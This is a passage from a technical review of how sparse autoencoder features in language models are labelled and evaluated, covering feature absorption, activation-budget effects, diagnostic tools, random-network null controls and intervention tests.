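The hole results from the training objective. Suppose a batch contains 100 words that start with S, and five of them are "short". Suppose also that the S direction and the direction for the rest of the meaning of "short" are at right angles, and that each has length 1 and is present at strength 1. The SAE can reconstruct all 100 words perfectly in two ways. With separate features, the S feature is active on all 100 words and the "short" feature on five. With absorption, the S feature is active only on the 95 words that aren't "short". The "short" feature has an activation of √2 on its five words, and its decoder vector points halfway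 between the two directions.

| Quantity that training may limit | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all activations | 105 | 102.1 |
| Number of active features, summed over words | 105 | 100 |
| Batch penalty used in C2R | 12.2 | 12.9 |

Most SAEs limit one of the first two quantities, and Jin and colleagues prove that limiting either one favours absorption when the reconstruction is equally good. The S feature can stay inactive on "short" if its encoder vector is the S direction minus the "short" direction. The dot product is then 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". The decoder vector can still be exactly the S direction, so inspecting it would not reveal that the feature misses "short".

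Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause by training a small SAE on artificial data with four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one property occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the feature for the second did not activate when both were present, and the decoder vector of the feature for the first contained both properties.

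"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure counts a case only if the main feature is completely silent and a single other feature clearly takes over, so it probably underestimates the problem. The measure also requires a concept that someone can already define and train a probe for, so it can't be used to search a neuron dictionary for unknown holes.

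A feature that covers only part of a concept is not always faulty. In another SAE, one feature responds to words starting with lowercase "l" and another to words starting with uppercase "L". Neither covers every word that starts with L, but they divide those words by case, so a label that specifies the case describes each feature completely.

### How many features may be active at once

A feature in a TopK SAE can also be inactive because other features scored higher. The SAE computes a score for every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. A rewording that slightly raises other features' scores can therefore push a feature out of the top k even if its own score has not changed.

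Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs with three sizes and three budgets on GPT-2. They had GPT-4o paraphrase texts and measured how often a feature active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. The table gives averages for the features they call rare, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

| Factor | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
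|---|---|---|---|
| Budget k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Number of features (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising the budget, k, lowered sensitivity by almost 15 points, while the number of features had little effect. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would have meant picking the least stable SAE. Among all active features, the group closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the group farthest from it.

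This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. At least two differences between the tests could explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues average the representations of up to 64 tokens into one vector before applying the SAE, although the SAE learned to reconstruct single tokens. This dilutes any feature that depends on one word. A larger k also means that weaker activations count as active. With k at 128, features ranked around 40th on the original text dropped out 20% of the time, and those ranked around 120th dropped out 94% of the time. An SAE with k at 32 would never have counted either group. Some of the decline therefore probably comes from including borderline activations rather than from the same features becoming less reliable.

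The results also cover only a minority of features. In the largest SAE with the largest budget, 11,892 features were active at least once, but the averages exclude the nearly three quarters of them that were active on less than 0.5% of inputs.

Paraphrases can also remove what a feature tracks. In one pair, "favorite color" became "most cherished color", and a feature was no longer active. If that feature responds to the word "favorite", its inactivity was correct, and a label such as "preferences" would be wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some features may track wording.

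### FADE: reading the fault from a pattern of scores

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score a label on four measures and use the pattern of scores to diagnose the fault. The first three compare the label with the feature's activations:

- *Clarity* is high if texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do.
- *Responsiveness* is high if, among existing texts, those that a judge says contain the concept have higher activations than those that don't.
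- *Purity* uses the same ratings, and is high if strong activations occur only on texts with the concept.

The fourth, faithfulness, measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the concept more common in the model's output.

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". Clarity is low because a language model given this label writes about belts in the wrong sense. Responsiveness and purity are high, and Puri and colleagues conclude that the label is close but not specific enough. Another feature's label captures the main concept, but purity is low because the feature also responds strongly to unrelated things. In that case the feature is at fault, or at least the label is, for naming only one of the feature's uses.

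The diagnosis of the "belt" feature is right, but the scores alone don't establish it. Texts about leather belts would have lowered responsiveness too, if the roughly 500 texts the judge rated had included enough of them. A correct label on a feature with low sensitivity could produce the same pattern, because texts written from the label would often fail to activate the feature, while existing texts that should activate it but don't would be too rare to show up in the sample.

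Adding Tian and colleagues' test helps to tell a faulty label from a faulty feature. If texts written from the label don't activate the feature but texts written from its examples do, the label is at fault. If neither set activates it, the feature probably misses some texts it should respond to, unless its examples share a condition that nobody noticed.

A better label can also show whether the original label or the feature is at fault. He et al. describe a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but texts written from that label did not activate it. SAEExplainer labelled it as responding to the word "Hates" in film titles, which is what it does respond to. The fault was therefore in the first label, since most verbs were never part of the feature's concept.

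FADE's scores also fall as SAEs grow. Neuronpedia's labels had an average clarity of 0.43 with 16,000 features and 0.29 with 65,000. Labels that Puri and colleagues wrote themselves scored 0.57 and 0.46. The gap between the two sets of labels at each size shows how much clarity can improve with better labels. Puri and colleagues suspect that scores drop with size because larger SAEs learn finer concepts that are harder to put into words, but declining sensitivity would have the same effect.

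### DECODE: five diagnoses

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a system that asks people to make the diagnosis. A user goes through three stages:

1. Compare pairs of features whose decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.40, and look for pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily.
2. Read a feature's active examples, which come from all levels of its activation range, and decide whether labels from three different language models fit them.
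3. If the labels don't fit, decide whether they missed a pattern or whether there is no pattern to find.

Three experts used the system on an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. Each spent about two hours and gave 85 to 106 features a final diagnosis by hand. A classifier trained on each expert's judgements then assigned diagnoses to the remaining features.

| Category | Meaning | Features assigned, by expert |
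|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary | 57, 18, 42 |
| Well-explained | The labels fit the examples | 8,403, 7,567, 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | 70, 1,187, 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 731, 243, 590 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123, 7,369, 7,613 |

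These counts are rough. One of the researchers, with help from a language model, labelled 233 of the features as a reference. The experts' own judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against it, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29, measured by F1 averaged over the five categories. The reference features included many hard cases, so the classifier may do better elsewhere. Combining the three experts gave 0.62, but each of the 233 features had a manual judgement from at least one expert, so this figure doesn't apply to the other 16,000 features.

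The conclusion that noisy features far outnumber faulty labels has better support. Leaving aside splitting, noisy activation accounted for 69% to 81% of the faults each expert diagnosed by hand. But the experts didn't judge a random sample, and they could miss a pattern that wasn't obvious. One expert rejected the labels after finding few examples that matched the proposed description "missing", then accepted the labels after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted".

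DECODE treats agreement among the three language models as evidence that a label is right. The models may share biases, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and all three see only texts on which the feature is active. In the "Hello Tom" case, all of them would probably answer "Tom". DECODE also checks labels separately with detection, fuzzing and a third score, but "Tom" would pass these too if the corpus had no other Toms. One of the three models that write the labels also judges the detection and fuzzing tests.

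No stage of DECODE tests a feature on new text, although one of the experts asked for this. DECODE can therefore reveal a gap in what a feature responds to only if the feature that covers the gap appears in the same pair. This worked for a feature that responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which has its own feature. Each label looked right until an expert compared the two.

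It would probably not work for "short". The decoder vectors of features 6510 and 1085 have cosines of roughly 0.6 and 0.12 with the S direction. If they have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is about 0.07, far below the threshold of 0.40, so an expert would never see the pair. Feature 6510 would probably count as well-explained.

### Choosing a repair

| Test result | Likely fault | Repair |
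|---|---|---|
| Texts written from the examples activate the feature, but texts written from the label don't | Label too broad or wrong | Rewrite the label, showing the language model the silent texts as well, and test it on new ones |
| The examples share a word form, topic or tone that the label omits | Missed syntax or context | Ask for a new label with a prompt about the missing kind of pattern |
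| Both kinds of new text fail, and another feature supplies the concept | Absorption | Describe the coverage as partial and use the features together, or retrain the SAE |
| The feature drops out when the wording changes, and it was close to the cutoff | Crowded activity budget | Disregard activations near the cutoff, or retrain with a smaller k or a stability objective |
| Strong activations fall into several coherent groups | Several unrelated uses | List every use in the label |
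| Readers find no pattern at any level of activation | Noisy activation | Leave the feature unlabelled, or retrain |

Retraining can reduce absorption in at least two ways. One is to train a Matryoshka SAE, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which has to reconstruct its input several times, first from a small group of features and then from larger groups that include the first. If the S feature is in the small group and the "short" feature isn't, the S feature has to be active on "short", or the first reconstruction will lack the S direction. This prevented absorption in an artificial example like the one above. But Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity still falls as Matryoshka SAEs get larger, so either absorption isn't the whole problem or this design doesn't fully remove it.

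Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty on pairs of features with similar decoder vectors. For each feature, they sum its squared activations across the batch and take the square root, then add the pair's two results. In the example with 100 words, this penalty is lower for separate features, so training now favours them. Their proof requires the general feature to be strong enough relative to the specific one, which was true of 88.1% of the absorption cases they checked. They report less absorption with little loss of reconstruction, and list Matryoshka SAEs as reconstructing less well.

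To address crowded budgets, Huang and colleagues train the SAE on texts paired with paraphrases. They add a penalty whenever a feature that is active on the original text doesn't rank above the features just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. On texts not used for tuning, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely changed the reconstruction error. It didn't help on Gemma 2 9B, where 18% of inputs had a nearly tied cutoff, compared with 54% in GPT-2. It makes sense to measure that share before retraining an SAE to fix crowded budgets.

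Most people who use a public neuron dictionary can't retrain its SAE. If they want to detect a concept they can already define, such as a first letter or a harmful request, a probe trained on labelled examples may be the better tool. Chanin and colleagues found that none of the SAE features they tested identified first letters as well as a probe did.

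## Comparing results with random vectors and untrained networks

A label can predict a feature's activity very well without describing anything the network learned. The pattern may come from the corpus or just from sorting it. Some arithmetic shows why random directions in BERT could look as meaningful as its neurons.

Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000 clusters of 100 similar texts each, such as recipes or weather reports, and we take the dot product of every text with a random vector. If the cluster averages have a standard deviation of 1 and the texts within a cluster have a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest cluster average will be about 3.2 and the next about 2.9. Typically, seven or eight of the top ten texts will then come from one cluster. If that cluster contains recipes, a viewer might correctly report that the top examples are mostly recipes, although nobody trained the vector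 to detect anything.

A null control repeats the procedure with one learned component replaced by a random one. If the score hardly changes, it is not evidence that the learned component matters.

| Random ingredient | What stays the same | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The example texts | The viewer or labelling model | People or models find patterns in anything |
| The direction | The trained network and the corpus | Sorting alone gathers similar texts |
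| The label, taken from another feature | The feature and the judge | The judge's answers hardly depend on the label |
| Some or all of the SAE's weights | The trained network | The score doesn't require those weights to be learned |
| The network's weights | The corpus and the SAE's training | The score doesn't require a trained network |

The bird classifiers with car prototypes were a control of the same kind, with the projection images as the unrelated ingredient.

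### Random labels and an untrained SAE

Paulo and colleagues included two of these controls when they scored labels for Gemma 2 9B. The table gives median scores, with the range of the middle half of features in brackets.

| Condition | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Trained SAE | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

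The judge does poorly with random labels, so it can't do well by guessing from the snippets alone. But random labels are easy to beat. A label for cooking will rarely fit a feature for program code, so even a vague label on the right subject will do better. The untrained SAE is a better comparison. Three quarters of its features scored below 0.60 on detection, while three quarters of the trained SAE's features scored above 0.62.

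Paulo and colleagues also used both controls for intervention scores, which measure how well a label fits the text a model writes while someone changes the feature's activation. Trained features with their own labels again scored higher than either control.

### SAEs trained on untrained networks

An SAE with random weights fails even on a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the opposite combination and trained SAEs on random networks. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

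- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs.

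Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the representation had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. For every SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and then evaluated the labels by fuzzing, scored by AUC.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores were similar. The random networks did worse than the trained one in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as models grew. On ordinary measures of reconstruction, the random networks were also closer to the trained one than to the noise control.

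These results look less strange once one considers what a random network does to its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of properties, nearly all zero, and each column of D is the direction for one property. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z.

Because z stays the same when the directions change, an SAE can still find the same properties. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which Heap and colleagues tested by passing word vectors through a small random network. Its outputs were, if anything, easier to reconstruct from a few active features. So "papers" still has a recognisable representation deep inside an untrained model. The noise control removes this regularity at the start by giving "papers" a different vector each time it appears.

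The trained and random networks did differ in how widely a feature's activation was spread across different tokens. For each feature, Heap and colleagues added up the activation on each token over the feature's top examples and computed the entropy of that distribution. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, while in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. High-entropy features in the random networks also tended to have poor label scores. Only the trained network had features that responded to many different tokens and still had labels that predicted their activity well.

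In the published examples, one feature from layer 20 of a random network responds to the token "Stark", and its top examples mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Another responds to "lat", both in "latimes" and in the surname Dovlatov. One feature of the trained network is active on "Development", but its top examples all name economic development bodies, so the context may matter as well as the word. However, the labelling model described the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, when the token alone would have been enough.

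Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to average label scores. They tested one family of models on one corpus, with one labelling model. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

SAEs trained on a trained transformer can score very differently from SAEs trained on a random one when the test has known right answers. Shi and colleagues describe a test on a transformer trained on records of chess games, in which researchers tried to reconstruct the board from the active SAE features. The best SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random transformer. Heap and colleagues reply that chess may be a special case, because useful concepts in chess need not be rare, whereas many concepts in language are tied to rare words. The chess test also needed another control, because features in layer 1 scored 0.52 even though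 probes found little information about the board there. The score was high mostly because many pieces were still on their starting squares, and it fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded those squares.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared a fully trained SAE with three baselines:

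- With a *frozen decoder*, the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values and everything else learns.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder vectors stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each decoder vector can learn but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The table gives results for one type of SAE with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from the best one or five features. Editing measures whether changing feature activations can alter one fact in the model's output without altering others. For example, a successful edit would make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

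| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 random features per SAE and scored the labels by detection. Scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

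Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. I think "match" is too strong, because the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline does well on both.

The editing scores should also be compared with the score for an edit that does nothing, which is about 0.5. This is because the score averages two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, and an edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above this baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so Shi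 and colleagues treat only layer 12 as informative for this comparison.

The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing, but it is much less random than it sounds. A vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that value. That is a strong alignment in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. It is also about the alignment that feature 6510, from an ordinary trained SAE, had with the "starts with S" direction. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random vector has almost no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature, but a decoder vector may not need to get that close to be useful. Their stricter versions are more informative. With a required cosine of 0.95, a vector's cosine with a direction at right angles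 to its starting value can reach only about 0.31, yet editing still scored 0.681.

Both frozen-decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, which determines the examples, so their good label scores are weak evidence about whether random detectors look interpretable. Only the frozen-encoder baseline tests that. It did much worse, though 30% of its features still scored above 0.7, which is a lot for detectors that nobody trained.

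Korznikov and colleagues ran each condition three times and tested whether the fully trained SAE was better than the baselines. It was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs each, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. Shi and colleagues add that the unfrozen parts of every baseline still learn. They also report that a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs in a separate test of controlling how GPT-2 identifies a sentence's indirect object.

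The evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction is stronger. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions that were active at very different rates. Three of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all among the most frequently active. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. On real activations, though, frozen versions of TopK were also competitive with the trained version.

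A smaller comparison on images gave mixed results. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, by displaying images from several levels of each feature's activation. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 looked more coherent than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Knockoffs for features related to a task

Someone who searches thousands of features for ones related to a task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, will find some by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that serve as individual null controls. He started with the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and proceeded as follows:

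1. Generate a knockoff for each feature. The knockoffs should have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but contain no extra information about whether a review is positive.
2. Train one classifier on all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
3. For each feature, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
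4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1. Select the features with W ≥ t.

The procedure works because an irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative W values therefore estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 features could have had a W of −0.158 or below, because a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 13/129, just over the limit of 0.1.

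The method guarantees that at most 10% of selected features are false on average over repeated uses, so more than 10% of a particular set of 129 could be false. The guarantee also depends on knockoffs that imitate the features properly. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which fits SAE features badly. For example, one selected feature was active on only 5% of sentences, so most of its values are exactly zero, but a normally distributed knockoff almost never has a value of exactly zero. The 10% figure is therefore better read as a target than as a guaranteed average.

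Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no information relevant to the task. The method doesn't support this, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. It can miss a relevant feature because another feature carries the same information or because the sample is too small. Selection also doesn't show that the network learned the feature for this task, since a feature of an untrained network that is active on the word "awful" could pass the same test.

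### Three explanations

*Random networks may have features that are easy to describe.* This is the best explanation of Heap and colleagues' main result, given that token identity survives, entropy is low and the noise control failed. A direct test would compare texts that use the same word in different senses. If the explanation is right, a random network's "Stark" feature should respond to Tony Stark and Starkville alike, and labels that specify a context should score well only for the trained network. If labels for the two networks scored equally well on these texts, token identity alone would not explain the result.

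*The metrics may be too coarse.* If so, a harder test on the same SAEs should distinguish conditions that the usual scores do not. Heap and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. Their SAE for Pythia-1B with a very small dictionary and only four active features reconstructed the model's representations much worse than their standard one, but had similar label scores. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' results but attributed them partly to the labelling pipeline.

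Other metrics have failed similar checks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for images with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The paper's own matching scores were clearly lower for both controls, but CKNNA, which compares nearest neighbours in two representations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited a standard collection of SAE tests and recommended dropping two of them. According to Shi and colleagues, an ideal SAE built from the correct directions and activations of artificial data scored lower on one of these two tests than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

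*Training the SAE may add little.* So far the evidence is against this as a general claim, since frozen encoders do clearly worse on labels and frozen decoders do worse on editing. It would gain support if SAEs with random parts did about as well as fully trained ones on tests with known answers, on editing at several sites, and on labels tested with difficult counterexamples. It is plausible that the exact decoder directions matter less than people assume, since the soft-frozen versions did so well.

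The two main experiments bear on different explanations. Heap and colleagues fully trained their SAEs, so their result can't show that SAE training is useless. Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models, so their result can't show that features come from the corpus alone. Coarse metrics could contribute to both results.

### Reporting a score with its null

Anyone who publishes a score for examples or labels should also report the score of a matched null control and the difference between the two. For Paulo and colleagues' trained SAE, the detection entry would be "0.74; SAE with random weights, 0.54; difference, 0.20". For Korznikov and colleagues' label scores, it would be "0.90; soft-frozen decoder, 0.88; difference, 0.02". The small difference in the second entry shows that the 0.90, though high, is no evidence for the exact decoder directions.

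The control should match the claim. For the claim that a network learned a concept, the control is an untrained network. For the claim that an SAE's training found the concept, it is an SAE with random weights. For the claim that a label is specific, it is the labels of similar features. Everything else should be the same in both conditions, including any filter that removes rare features. Korznikov and colleagues also recommend doing several runs and comparing each metric separately.

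*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies this rule to test whether SAEs trained from different starting points learn the same decoder vectors. In some runs with limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of that of random vectors.

Comparing averages isn't enough to justify presenting individual features. Suppose 10,000 features have label scores, and 2,000 of them score above 0.85. If 5% of null features also score above 0.85, about 500 of the 10,000 could do so without training. Up to a quarter of the 2,000 might then be no better than the null, and readers shown only the best ten couldn't tell.

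## Testing what the vector does to the output

A feature's examples and label describe the inputs that activate it. Even when the examples are typical and the label is accurate, the feature may affect the model's output in a way that neither suggests. Anyone who wants to steer a model or explain one of its answers therefore also needs to know how the feature affects the output.

### One feature, two descriptions

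An SAE feature's encoder vector determines its top examples, but its decoder vector determines how the feature changes the model's representation. For example, a representation might have two numbers, one for business content and one for how strongly the model predicts the word "war". If a feature's encoder vector is (1, 0) and its decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8), its top examples will be the texts with the most business content. But raising its activation by 5 adds (3, 4) to the representation, which increases the "war" number more than the business number.

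*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a real feature much like this one. It is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, and amplifying it pushes the output toward the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature is about trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars.

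They compared three kinds of evidence from which a language model can write a label:

- *MaxAct* uses texts that activate the feature, as most neuron dictionaries do.
- *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that turns the model's final representation into a score for every token. The labelling model sees the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
- *TokenChange* fixes the feature at a high activation while the model reads 32 random snippets, and records which tokens' scores change most.

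VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but it leaves out everything that later layers do with the vector. TokenChange runs the model, so it includes their effects.

The researchers then tested each label in two ways. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For outputs, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge read the label and tried to pick the matching set of texts from the three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

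Labels from examples did better on the input test and labels from output tokens did better on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15–30%). Combining all three kinds of evidence usually worked best on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6–10%.

The input test is lenient, since a label that is much too broad can pass if one of its five sentences activates the feature strongly. The output test may favour labels written from token lists, because strongly amplifying a feature can make the model repeat the tokens that feature promotes. But whatever the exact margins, a label can do well on one test and badly on the other. Only the output test would show that a label is useless for steering.

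### Labels that fail under intervention

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already found this problem in labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons of GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. Even for these neurons, only 64% of the test strings that fitted a label activated its neuron, and the labels covered only half of the strings that did activate the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

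To test effects, Huang and colleagues used an interchange intervention, which copies a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a neuron's label is "years". The model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the neuron gets the activation it had on "The year after 1990 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should answer 1991. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied.

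This test is hard for a single neuron to pass. If the model spreads the year over many neurons, swapping one will fail even when its label correctly describes its share of the information. Even so, a failure means the label can't be used to choose which neuron to edit.

Conversely, some features have effects that are easier to describe than their examples. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next, but those contexts have no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. One word is enough to describe its effect, but explaining its activation would mean explaining how the model predicts that reputation is about to come up.

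Paulo and colleagues' intervention score measures how much easier it is to guess the label after reading text written under the intervention. If a scoring model gives the label a log-probability of −20 after ordinary text and −14 after the altered text, the score is 6. Strong interventions can get high scores just by making the model repeat itself, so they compare features at a fixed strength. They define strength as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention, which measures how much the intervention changes the model's predictions.

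In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features with poor example-based labels were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects. Such features plausibly become more common towards the end of the network, where the model produces its next-word prediction, but confirming this would require results from more than one layer.

Choosing features by activation also gives mixed results for steering. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, among 131,072 features in a layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agents could write texts and measure activations, but they couldn't test steering. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on separating texts with the concept from similar texts without it, close to the 98.9 for features chosen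 by experts. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because some of the experts' features came from public steering presets, so they had probably been picked for their effects. The steering strengths also came from different procedures. Still, near-perfect selectivity didn't guarantee a strong effect.

### Changing one feature and nothing else

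Measuring a feature's effect requires changing its activation while leaving the rest of the representation alone. One procedure is to encode the representation h as a list of activations z, change one entry to get z′, and give the model the decoded result, Dz′ + c. Because an SAE never reconstructs h perfectly, this also removes the reconstruction error, e = h − (Dz + c), so the measured effect combines both changes.

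Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend adding the error back:

h′ = Dz′ + c + e = h + D(z′ − z).

The constant and the error cancel, so the edit adds only the change in activation times the feature's decoder vector.

For example, suppose h = (4, 3, 2) and the SAE has two active features, with decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and activations 4 and 2.5. With c = 0, the reconstruction is (4, 2.5, 0) and the error is (0, 0.5, 2). The rest of the model computes s = 0.5h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ and outputs s − 5, or zero if s − 5 is negative. We want to know how switching off the first feature changes the output.

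| What the model receives | Representation | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 3, 2) | 9 | 4 |
| First feature off, error kept | (0, 3, 2) | 7 | 2 |
| Reconstruction, nothing changed | (4, 2.5, 0) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Reconstruction, first feature off | (0, 2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0 |

Switching off the feature in the original model lowers the output by 2. If we switch it off in the reconstruction instead, the output is 4 lower than the original model's but the same as the unedited reconstruction's. Subtracting the drop caused by reconstruction alone would work if the output were s, but it fails when the model has a threshold.

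The error may be large even when an SAE appears to reconstruct almost everything. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs left 33.0% of the variance in other directions unexplained.

### Controls for an intervention

Keeping the error makes the edit precise, but the edited representation may still be abnormal for the model. For example, setting a feature's activation to 100 when it ordinarily stays below 10 may produce an effect that never occurs in ordinary use. Lamsiyah and colleagues list four controls, each for a different alternative explanation.

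| Control | Procedure | Alternative it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Run the whole procedure with z′ = z | The procedure itself causes the change |
| Matched size | Make an equally large change in a random direction or another feature | Any change of that size would do the same |
| Natural values | Use activations that the feature has on real texts | The effect occurs only at abnormal activations |
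| Off-target effects | Measure outputs that should stay the same | The edit disrupts the model generally |

If the error is kept, a null edit should leave the output exactly as it was, so any difference points to a mistake in the code.

"Matched size" can mean two things. Tan and colleagues add a random vector of the same length as the feature's vector, which tests whether the feature's direction matters more than an arbitrary one. But a random vector may hardly affect the output, which would make this test easy to pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead adjust the strength until the edits to different features change the model's predictions by the same amount, which tests whether the change is of the kind the label describes.

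Testing for off-target effects requires a specific prediction about what should stay the same. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by copying feature activations from a sentence with a different subject. They also copied activations from a sentence in which only some other noun had changed. They counted an edit as successful only if the first copy switched the verb and the second did not. A feature that responded to any plural noun would fail this test, though it could easily pass a test that used only the first copy.

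### Changing the answer through an unused route

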